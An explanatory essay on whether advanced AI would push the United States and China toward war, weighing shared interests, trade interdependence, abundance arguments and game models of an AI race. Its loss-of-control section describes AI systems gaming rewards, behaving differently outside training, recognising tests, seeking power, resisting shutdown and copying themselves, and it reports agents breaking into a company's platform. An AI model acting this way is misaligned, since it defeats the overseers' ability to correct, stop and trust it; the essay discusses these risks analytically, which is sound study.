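# Would Advanced AI Lead Major Powers to War? Shared Interests, Competition and Miscalculation

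## The claim and what its terms mean

A major power is a state able to fight a large war far from home and to shape world politics. The question of whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would lead such states to war mainly concerns the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and both have nuclear weapons, and to a lesser degree Russia. Some people think AI gives these states little reason to fight, since all of them want to survive, prosper and keep AI under control. Others reply that states with common interests have often fought, and that AI adds new reasons to strike early and new ways to misjudge a rival.

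### States without a ruler, and deterrence

No authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler rather than disorder. A state that fears another cannot call for help as a person can call the police, or sue over a broken promise as a firm can sue over a broken contract. The United Nations Security Council comes closest to such an authority, but the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto there, so it cannot act against any of them. Each state therefore looks after its own safety, and a promise between states lasts only as long as both sides find it worth keeping.

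States therefore rely on deterrence, which means convincing a rival that attacking would leave it worse off. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned, Karl Mueller describes two ways to deter through defence or threats. Denial means making the attack likely to fail, for instance by hardening or hiding the target. Punishment means threatening to hit back. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, whose logic the World Economic Forum (2018) summarised as "If you punch me, I'll punch you back." For that threat to work, the victim's weapons must survive the first strike, and the attacker must believe that they will. Mueller adds that punishment works badly against secret attacks, such as sabotage or hacking, because the victim may not know whom to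 punish.

### AGI, superintelligence and the state of the competition

Most AI in military use so far is narrow, meaning it handles one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance on a par with the most competent humans, while *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. People can therefore agree on what current systems do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts who gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They note that the estimated dates have since become much earlier, and that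 a few writers think AGI already exists.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. It matters for war mainly because of how fast it might arrive. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation could build a better one more quickly. This process, known as an intelligence explosion, could turn a small lead into a very large one. The term also has a political use, in which it covers AI in general, including systems that fall far short of the technical definition. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the two presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

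In late 2026 the United States leads China in AI by some months. Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models across many tests, gave 65 points to the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 to the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could no longer follow American work closely, for instance by training their models on the answers of American ones. By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap was around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November Washington made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad.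 Such remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, which also cites a forecast by the bank UBS that Chinese firms could make nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors by 2028. China does better in adoption, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already in wide use across the American economy.

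### The argument in three premises

The case for calm has this form:

1. Major powers share their most important interests.
2. States that share their most important interests do not fight one another.
3. Advanced AI leaves both facts in place.

Therefore war between major powers is not a significant risk from AI.

This is a composite. Different people hold different strands of it, and no well-known author seems to defend the whole.

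Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2024) offers some support for the first premise. He recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other's ambitions as a mortal threat, yet found "islands of shared interests" once they began to talk about nuclear weapons. He concludes only that Washington and Beijing should explore arms control for AI. The premise is a stronger claim, that the *most important* interests are common ones. Governments sometimes talk as if this were true. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more guarded. He wanted a dialogue on shared risks but warned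 that "our interests will not always coincide" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Nuclear weapons provide the best support for the second premise. If a war would destroy both sides, neither gains by starting one, and *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives this as the reason the world has done fairly well at avoiding nuclear war. But the essay rejects the third premise. It argues that when AI automates research, some of the conditions behind the present peace will change or disappear, and there may be no peaceful arrangement left that everyone has an interest in keeping.

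The political scientist James Fearon comes closest to defending the third premise. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he contends that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or a perfect defense against its weapons, so even a state with a huge AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps thinks that AGI, once it exists, could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states.

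Kreps and Fearon both qualify their optimism. Kreps sees the danger in the years before AGI, when governments will be guessing at each other's progress. Fearon worries less about war between major powers than about individuals and small groups using AGI to make weapons of mass destruction. His view shows how narrow the conclusion is, since AI could be very dangerous without leading to war between major powers.

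### What "shared interests" can mean

The phrase "shared interests" appears in both of the first two premises, and the argument works only if it means the same thing in each. The phrase has at least three meanings.

Two states may want the *same outcome*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump named a mutual interest in energy flowing through the Strait of Hormuz. If both governments do want the strait open, they have no reason to fight over it, though they may still argue about who should keep it open. If both want to lead in AI, however, they want different outcomes, because each wants to be ahead of the other.

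They may want to avoid the *same disaster*. Nuclear war is the standard example, and an AI that escapes all human control is a newer one. They may also *gain from the same trade*, as when each sells the other what it makes more cheaply. Both then want the trade to happen, but each wants a larger share of the proceeds. A state that fears a rival may also care about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with that rival, and may turn down a profitable deal because the rival would profit more. Washington and Beijing are both doing something like this with advanced chips. Washington lets China buy only Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence, and Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has in effect blocked its import to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

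The second meaning matters most for the argument about war because it most clearly fits the United States and China. It can also hold while the two countries quarrel bitterly. On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their technological lead over China (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Just before the summit, Washington had issued its new chip rules and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

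Suppose Washington prefers an American lead in AI to a Chinese one, Beijing prefers the reverse, and both rank catastrophe last. They would share an interest in avoiding catastrophe and still compete for the lead. There is also no obvious compromise on the size of that lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied "the larger, the better", a goal that two rival countries cannot both achieve.

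A shared fear of catastrophe also does not stop a government from risking one. Suppose Washington values leading at 100, coming second at 90 and catastrophe at 0. A policy that secures the lead but carries a probability *p* of catastrophe is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 90 whenever *p* is below 10 percent. If catastrophe is much worse, at −900, the policy is worth 100 − 1,000*p*, and the break-even point falls to 1 percent. A worse catastrophe lowers the risk that a calculating government would accept, but not to zero as long as leading is worth more than coming second. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. They think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or group of states could resist the state that holds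 it.

The three-premise argument, as it stands, is weakest here. If "shared" means wanting the same outcome, the second premise is plausible, though states can still blunder into a war that neither wants. But then the first premise is false on the issue in dispute, because each state wants to lead. If "shared" means fearing the same disaster, the first premise is easy to grant, but the second needs an argument that this fear would always outweigh the quarrel, even in a crisis, when each side may expect the other to back down. Bargaining theorists have studied in detail how such quarrels end in war even when both sides would prefer a settlement.

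### Wars from AI, and when a risk is significant

The phrase "from AI" in the conclusion can refer to three different relations between AI and war, which are easily confused. We can tell them apart by imagining the same world without advanced AI and asking what would happen to the war.

AI caused a war if the war would not have happened without it. The clearest example would be an attack on a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war against a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but less hard if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

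AI made a war more likely if the war might have happened without AI but would have been less probable. For example, Taiwan's status was in dispute long before modern AI, but Taiwan now makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives both sides another reason to care who controls it. A government might also go to war over an old grievance because it believes AI will bring a quick win. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues from history that aggressors often attack because they believe a new technology will let them win quickly. Germany in 1914 trusted its railways and its plan to defeat France quickly. AI could create a similar illusion, for example that a sudden strike could eliminate the enemy's leadership.

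If a war would have happened without AI, then AI was only a means of fighting it. Such wars will probably become common because armed forces are adopting AI fast, although AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that they are keeping it out of nuclear decisions. A drone that picks its own targets in such a war is not evidence against the three-premise argument unless one side expected to win because of the drone.

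AI can also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues list several ways it might do so, such as helping to monitor arms-control agreements, correcting the errors of judgement that lead to war, or letting states make binding promises. The relevant measure is therefore AI's net effect, the probability of war with advanced AI minus the probability without it, which could be negative.

Whether an increase in the chance of war is *significant* depends on the damage as well as the probability. Brookings puts the death toll of the First World War at 10 million. If AI raised the chance of a war on that scale over some decade from 2 to 3 percent, to use purely illustrative figures, most people would call the increase small, but it would add 100,000 expected deaths. A large nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people. AI can also change how deadly a war is. If the chance stayed at 2 percent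 but automated weapons doubled the toll to 20 million, expected deaths would rise by 200,000.

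## The shared interest in prosperity

All major powers want to be rich, and war is expensive. Long before AI, people argued that this should keep the peace. Some now add that AI could make every country so much richer that fighting over resources would stop making sense.

### Angell and the war of 1914

The best-known version of the older argument is *The Great Illusion* (1910) by the English writer Norman Angell, which started from the naval race between Britain and Germany. Each government said it was arming only to defend itself. But defence makes sense only if somebody has a motive to attack, so Angell asked what an attacker would gain. The usual answer was that military power makes a nation prosperous, because strong countries can take land and trade from weak ones. Angell thought this belonged to an earlier stage of history.

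Angell's reason was that modern wealth rests on credit and contracts. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the collapse would ruin German merchants too, because German trade depended on English credit. A conqueror who wants to avoid this has to respect the enemy's property, which then stays with its owners. When Germany annexed Alsace, Angell wrote, no individual German obtained any Alsatian property. He compared conquest to the City of London annexing the county of Hertford, which would not make any Londoner richer.

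He also pointed out that Belgian government bonds paying 3 percent sold at 96, while German ones paying the same sold at 82. Investors therefore accepted a return of about 3.1 percent from Belgium but wanted about 3.7 percent from Germany, although Germany had a far stronger army. Norway's credit was likewise better than Russia's. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Belgium could be rich and lightly armed partly because other countries' armies protected it. The great powers had guaranteed its neutrality since 1839, and Germany broke that guarantee in August 1914.

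Angell wrote that "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits", yet many people remember him as the man who declared war impossible just before it broke out. Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, shows that this is unfair. In a letter of March 1913, Angell called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely", and when the New York Times repeated the misreading in 1915, he protested within two days. Angell may once have predicted lasting peace, since Wyne also quotes Jacob Heilbrunn, whom he presents as a defender of Angell, as saying that Angell predicted in 1914 that European powers would never fight each other again. Alex de Waal, in the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, agrees that the book's claim was that war is irrational, and that naive but common beliefs drive countries into it.

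Angell's hope for peace therefore depended on enough people understanding that conquest does not pay. Fewer would then want to attack, and everyone would have less need to arm. Some readers already accepted the economic argument. In a review titled *The Great Illusion*, The Spectator's reviewer wrote that Angell was preaching to the converted, because war is always unprofitable in material terms.

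The war then proved Angell right about the costs, but it undermined the idea that a common interest in trade would prevent war. Britain was Germany's largest export market, yet the two countries fought for four years. A government can know that war will make it poorer and still fight, for instance because it expects war to come sooner or later and would rather win than lose. One critic had told Angell before the war that although the victor no doubt suffers, the loser may suffer more. *The European Anarchy*, a book written during the war, traces the conflict to states living in a "state of nature" and describes Germany as discontented with a world that other empires had already occupied. Germany had been growing richer for decades, so more prosperity alone would not have removed that grievance.

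The outbreak of war in 1914 refutes the strong form of the second premise, that states which share their most important interests never fight, if prosperity counts as such an interest. It does not show that trade has no effect, because trade might have made war less likely without preventing it. Scholars still disagree about whether trading partners fight less in general.

### Copeland: what states expect from trade

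The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care about the trade they expect to have in future rather than its current volume. A country that depends on imports has a reason to keep the peace as long as it expects the imports to continue. If it expects a rival to cut them off, the same dependence gives it a reason to seize what it may soon be unable to buy.

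A simple formula makes the point. Let *B* be the benefit of trade that continues, *C* the cost of losing it after the economy has come to depend on it, and *p* the chance that it continues. The expected value of peaceful trade is then

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose *B* is 50, *C* is 80, and the country values going to war at −30. If it thinks today's trade is 90 percent likely to continue, peace is worth 45 − 8 = 37, far more than war. If it thinks the same trade is only 30 percent likely to continue, peace is worth 15 − 56 = −41, and war looks slightly better. War starts to look better than peace when the chance falls below about 38 percent.

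Japan in 1941 fits this well. It bought most of its oil from the United States, and when Washington cut off the supply that summer, Japanese leaders chose to take the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies by force. Germany in 1914 is a harder case. Copeland argues that German leaders feared losing access to markets and raw materials, but Germany's trade was still growing, so the argument depends on how one reads their private expectations. Governments that already expect a war also often restrict trade with the enemy in advance, so pessimism about trade can be a result of the coming war as much as a cause of it.

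The United States and China are now testing the theory on advanced chips and rare earths. Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of electric motors and many weapons, and China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), traces the American restrictions to October 2022, when Washington first imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Washington later lowered the performance limits and added many more Chinese companies to its lists. In April 2025 it banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. China retaliated with restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals, and carmakers faced production stoppages.

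In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its licence to export many goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. Beijing suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026, and Washington lowered a tariff and suspended an export rule of its own. Washington also partly relaxed its chip policy, reversing the H20 ban and now licensing the stronger H200. But Washington's new chip rules and Beijing's threats before the Shenzhen summit showed that the truce had restored little trust.

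The truce gives Angell's argument some support, because each government backed off after finding that the other could hurt it badly. But the costs, which the Cairo Review essay puts at hundreds of billions of dollars for chip companies alone, did not stop either government from starting the trade conflict. Each country has also learned that the other will use trade as a weapon, which in Copeland's terms means a low *p*.

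Both are also preparing for a cut-off, China by making its own AI processors and Western countries by building their own supply of rare earths. In the formula, if *B* and *C* both shrink to 10, peace with a 30 percent chance of continued trade is worth 3 − 7 = −4, much better than a war valued at −30. Two countries that have finished separating their economies have little reason to fight over trade, though trade also gives them little reason to stay friendly. The dangerous period comes earlier, when each still depends on the other but no longer expects the trade to last. The United States and China are in that period now, at least for these goods.

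Still, chips are a less urgent need than oil was for Japan. An army cannot operate without oil, but a country without the best chips can still run its economy on older ones, though it falls behind in AI. Angell's reasoning also suggests that war would be a poor way to get chips, because a modern chip plant needs a steady flow of foreign machines, materials and expertise. A conqueror would probably capture a factory that no longer worked. War could still deny chips to a rival, and The Cairo Review essay warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that Taiwanese chips were bringing American companies close to AGI.

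### Drexler: a thousand times as much

Angell and Copeland both wrote about economies that grow by a few percent a year. In the conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Eric Drexler, an engineer and early theorist of nanotechnology, asks what would happen if AI made the world vastly richer within a period that leaders could plan for. His example is growth by a factor of 1,000, which would take roughly 200 years at the usual global rate of about 3.5 percent a year. The title alludes to the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

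If two parties each hold half of everything, the total grows by 50 percent, and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15 of the original total and has strong reason to resist. If the total instead grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90 percent, the other still ends up with 100 times the original total, which is 200 times what it had before. Drexler adds that trying to grab most of the gains would provoke a conflict that an offer of reasonable shares would avoid, and that the extra resources are not worth this risk. He says fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in such a world.

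Suppose a state holds 30 of the world's 100 units of resources and would have 60 if it fought and won a war. If cooperation raised the world's total to 1,000 and the state kept its 30 percent share, it would have 300, five times what it would have even after a war it was certain to win.

In this comparison, war rules out the growth. A more ambitious government might hope to fight and still end up with 600 of the 1,000. How tempting that is depends on how much the government values extra resources. Drexler uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling is worth the same amount, so going from 300 to 600 is worth as much as going from 30 to 60. Abundance therefore doesn't make the larger share less attractive, and can make the gamble worse only by giving the state more to lose. The table shows how likely victory would have to be before a state that values resources this way would choose to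 fight.

| Situation | Without war | After victory | After defeat | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 30 | 60 | 10 | 61% |
| Growth that a lost war would destroy | 300 | 600 | 10 | 83% |
| Growth that survives the war | 300 | 600 | 100 | 61% |

In the middle row, defeat means losing nearly all of a much greater wealth, so the state needs to be far more confident of winning. In the last row, the economy keeps its thousand units whoever wins, so abundance makes no difference. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for wars that would wreck the AI economy. It is weak for a quick, limited war that leaves the data centres and factories standing, or one that a government *believes* will be like that.

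*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler's 2024 article with the same title as the talk, acknowledges the problem with the logarithmic scale in a note. It argues in response that people do not value every doubling equally. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about getting $200,000, but much less about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. Both windfalls look wonderful from today's position. The article adds that this reasoning works only if leaders face something like a single decision about the whole leap, rather than a series of small ones.

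This seems to be the crux. Governments mostly do decide step by step, and a state used to having 300 may come to see 600 as it once saw 60. To benefit from Drexler's argument, rival governments would have to agree early on how to divide the gains, while those gains still looked like a windfall, and then keep to the agreement once they arrived.

Governments would also have to believe in the gains. In 2018 Drexler said that they could not yet seriously discuss growth on this scale, and he wanted researchers to have policies ready for when governments could. His proposal depends on a change of opinion, as Angell's did. Rendall and colleagues mention a forthcoming article by Jens Jørund Tyssedal that calls abundance a mirage and argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

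### Who gains more, and who gains first

Even a government that believed in abundance might refuse a deal that made it ten times richer if its rival gained more. Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international politics, wrote in 1979 that insecure states have to ask who will gain more, rather than whether both will gain. Joseph Grieco, another political scientist, later expressed this concern for relative gains as a formula in which a state values a deal at *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is the rival's gain, and *k* is how much it minds gaining less.

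In the example, the state goes from 30 to 300 and gains 270, while its rival goes from 70 to 700 and gains 630. The deal is worth 270 − 360*k* to the state, so the state will turn it down if *k* is above 0.75. If the two instead split the 900 new units evenly, the gap in gains disappears, but the rival's share of the world total falls from 70 percent to 52 percent. The rival may then be the one to object, because growth can make both richer but cannot give both a larger share.

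Robert Powell argued in 1991 that a state has reason to worry about relative gains when its rival could later use the advantage to attack it. *k* should therefore be small when using force would do the attacker more harm than good. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* similarly suggests that advanced technology could make defence so strong that one country's resources need not threaten another's security, but it leaves the details, on which the argument depends heavily, for further work. For now, Washington behaves as if *k* were high in AI. CNAS, for example, recommends talking with China about AI while ensuring that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development.

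The problem is worse if the two countries grow at different times. The example had both growing tenfold together, but one may well do so before the other. If the rival reaches 700 while the state still has 30, the state's share of the total drops from 30 percent to about 4 percent. The state might recover when its own growth arrives, but until then it would have to trust a much stronger rival not to take advantage. Fear of such future weakness is one of the oldest explanations of war. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI-driven growth might remove scarcity as a source of conflict, but warn that uneven growth could shift the balance of power and so cause wars.

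The shift might be slower than you would expect from these numbers. According to CNAS, a country that builds AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than other means before it became richer or more powerful. This delay would give the slower country time to catch up or negotiate, but it would also postpone the abundance that is supposed to make everyone content.

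### Things that growth cannot multiply

Economic growth cannot increase the supply of some things states want, such as control of Taiwan or the position of most powerful country in the world. The South China Sea is a less convincing example than Drexler suggests, because the governments that quarrel over its fish and gas also quarrel over sovereignty. As other goods become plentiful, such things might even make up a larger share of what governments care about, because they would be among the few still scarce.

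Drexler suggests that growth can make everyone better off without changing their rank. In the future he describes in his 2018 talk, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people in the world have orbital spacecraft. This would suit those at the top and those who do not mind their place, but it does not help when two countries both want to be first. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* says only that abundance can ease the problem of status "to some degree", and it calls the wish for power over others a continuing problem.

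*Coercive Cooperation*, a later article by Drexler, assigns payoffs to two great powers choosing between cooperation and domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both try to dominate, either might win. Winning adds only 5 points because cooperation would already give each power nearly everything that resources can provide.

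Under these numbers, a state that was sure its rival would cooperate could still gain 5 points by betraying it. But if a rival that noticed the attempt would fight back, and each side would then have an even chance of winning, the contest would be worth 0 on average. A bid for domination is then a bad bet if the rival is more than 5 percent likely to notice in time.

In a note, the article concedes that 5 points may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc." This concession is large, because if winning is worth 120 instead of 100, the risk of discovery has to exceed about 23 percent before the attempt becomes a bad bet. The theory of abundance does not establish which number is right for Beijing or Washington. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that even competing powers can find arrangements that benefit everyone without sacrificing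 core interests. That is plausible when their core interests are compatible, but if two governments each regard control of the same island as a core interest, at least one of them will have to give something up.

The best reply to these objections is that many interests are satiable, meaning that past some point more resources add very little. People can eat only so much, and a country that can already feed, house and cure everyone gains little by doubling its income again. Suppose 250 units would give a government everything it wants. It would be just as happy with 300 as with 600, and would not accept even a small risk of war to get the other 300. This argument is stronger than the logarithmic one because it holds whether or not growth would survive the war. If both rivals had such interests, they would have little to fight over.

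The desire for prosperity probably describes most citizens better than their governments. A government that wants its people to live well can be satisfied with a modest share of the economy, but one that wants to be first cannot, however large the economy is. Even a government satisfied with 300 units has to consider whether a rival with 700 could take them away. If it is unsure, it will want more than prosperity requires, so that it has enough to be safe.

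## The shared interest in keeping AI under control

Rival powers can quarrel over AI's benefits even when those are abundant, but if an AI escaped everyone's control, they would have no benefits to divide. If any shared interest is strong enough to stop major powers from fighting over AI, it is probably their interest in preventing this. Some authors think it should also stop them from racing to develop AI.

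### Why loss of control would harm every power

People lose control of an AI system when it acts in ways they did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. This could happen because developers train modern systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than programming in goals line by line. As Rendall and colleagues explain, a capable system may find a way to earn the reward that its trainers did not anticipate. It may also behave well in training for reasons its trainers cannot see, then behave differently in use. Testing catches only some of these problems, because the most advanced systems can often recognise a test.

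An AI system would be more likely to achieve almost any goal if it had more resources, and less likely if somebody switched it off. Many researchers therefore expect a system whose goals differ from its makers' to seek power and resist shutdown. People could overpower a weak system that tried this, but a superintelligence might already have copied itself to computers around the world or persuaded people to leave it running.

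A superintelligent system outside human control would have no special reason to spare the country that built it, or that country's rivals. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, though they admit that the likelihood of this is controversial. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar concluded in a review the same year that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. A government can therefore agree that losing control would be terrible and still give the risk little thought.

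Smaller failures do not create the same common interest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This hurt one company and did little harm to Beijing. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because failures in complex systems interact in ways that nobody foresees. He argues that a country which handles accidents well could overtake one that reached advanced AI first, because the long-run outcome depends on AI's benefits minus its damage. If so, each country has a selfish reason to be careful with its own systems, which helps because it requires no treaty. But a government that thinks this way might also welcome its rival's accidents, as long as they stay in the rival's country. Countries most clearly share an interest in controlling AI to prevent the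 worst disasters, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

Terrorism is similar, because every major power would want to keep terrorists from using AI to design a dangerous virus. If a small group succeeded, the disease would cross borders, and the threat of retaliation might not deter a group with no territory to defend. Hackers, by contrast, can choose their targets, and governments have long tolerated those who attack only foreigners. Governments may also disagree about where the danger comes from. After the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

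### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that racing China to superintelligence would be a mistake for the United States, even under the assumptions usually used to justify it. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care above all about their own survival. Supporters of racing conclude from these assumptions that the United States must get there before China.

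Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if it arrived as a sudden leap. If AI improved gradually, rivals would build their own versions and keep up, or would see the danger early enough to interfere. But control is also most likely to fail during a sudden leap. Control methods that work on today's systems may not work on far more capable ones, and developers would have very little time to find new methods. A race leaves even less time and moves researchers from safety to capabilities.

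The damage would also be greater, because a system able to defeat the armed forces of every major power could defeat those of its own country too. Katzke and Futerman claim loss of control is both more likely and more harmful if superintelligence has the military value that would justify a race. They take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could lose even if it kept control of its AI. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup far easier. An American project to protect democracy from China might therefore end democracy at home. Chinese leaders should likewise worry about whoever ran a Chinese project. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival might attack the project before it succeeded.

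In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the danger. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety, while a country in a close race cannot. This is a serious argument, because if a race will happen anyway, the world may be better off with a careful state well ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires China to accept defeat without starting a war and Washington to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the current administration would do so.

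If America is about six or seven months ahead of China, it can spend at most six or seven months on extra safety work, and only by giving up its whole lead. A longer lead would allow more time but would also frighten China more. Katzke and Futerman think Beijing would tolerate an American project only if China had a good chance of winning the race, in which case Washington would have no time for extra safety work.

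More competitors increase the risk of losing control of AI, because the least careful one may determine the outcome. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But they note that if one state finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and publishes it, the others have strong reason to adopt it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

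Sharing safety methods is probably the easiest way for governments to cooperate, since it requires neither trust nor inspections. But they may keep the best methods to themselves because, unlike a lock on a nuclear weapon, which does not make the weapon more powerful, a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

The argument against racing is also narrow, because it addresses only a deliberate race to superintelligence. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, the dominant view in Washington is that America should keep a general technological lead over China, which need not involve such a race. A government that wants AI for economic growth and better weapons does not rely on the assumptions they criticise, but it could still approach superintelligence step by step without ever deciding to race for it.

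### The restraint game

A simple game shows how much depends on the fear of losing control. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or restrain themselves. The table gives the payoffs for one state, and the game is the same for the other.

| Choice | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, with no fear of losing control | 5 | 1 |
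| Race, with fear of losing control | 3 | 1 |

Without the fear of losing control of AI, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1, although both would get 4 if they held back. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its own.

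Now suppose that a state racing alone might lose control of what it builds. If success is worth 5, catastrophe is worth −5, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*, then racing alone is worth 5 − 10*p*. A 20 percent chance lowers the value to 3, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who may each be tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of game a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence.

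In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If the rival will restrain itself with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so restraint is better when *q* is above 50 percent. A state needs less confidence in its rival when racing is more dangerous. If racing alone is worth only 2, restraint is better when *q* is above about 33 percent. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0, so restraint is better when *q* is above about 11 percent.

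These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. With the payoffs in the table, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. Many people in government would probably put that chance far lower.

Both governments would also have to share the fear, because one unworried government is enough to start a race. Suppose Beijing thinks the chance is 20 percent and Washington thinks it is 2 percent. Racing alone is then worth 4.8 to Washington, so it races whatever Beijing does. Beijing can work this out, and it races too, because against a racing rival it gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back.

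Fear of catastrophe can be a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the US government considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as catastrophe, it will prefer the 10 percent risk. They respond that both countries would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. That is true if each can trust the other, but without that trust a frightened government might still race, for the reason in their example.

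They also suggest that two states could establish trust largely by showing each other that they are rational. This seems too optimistic. In a stag hunt, a rational state will race if it doubts that its rival will hold back, so knowing that a state is rational does not tell you what it will do. A promise of restraint is also weak evidence by itself. Even a state that plans to race wants its rival to hold back, since it then gets 3 instead of 1, so it has a reason to make the same promise as an honest state. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

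### What the formal models find

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two game models of the race to AGI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose simultaneously between a normal pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a larger benefit for being first, while the other still gains something from using the technology later. If the winner accelerated, its AGI is more dangerous.

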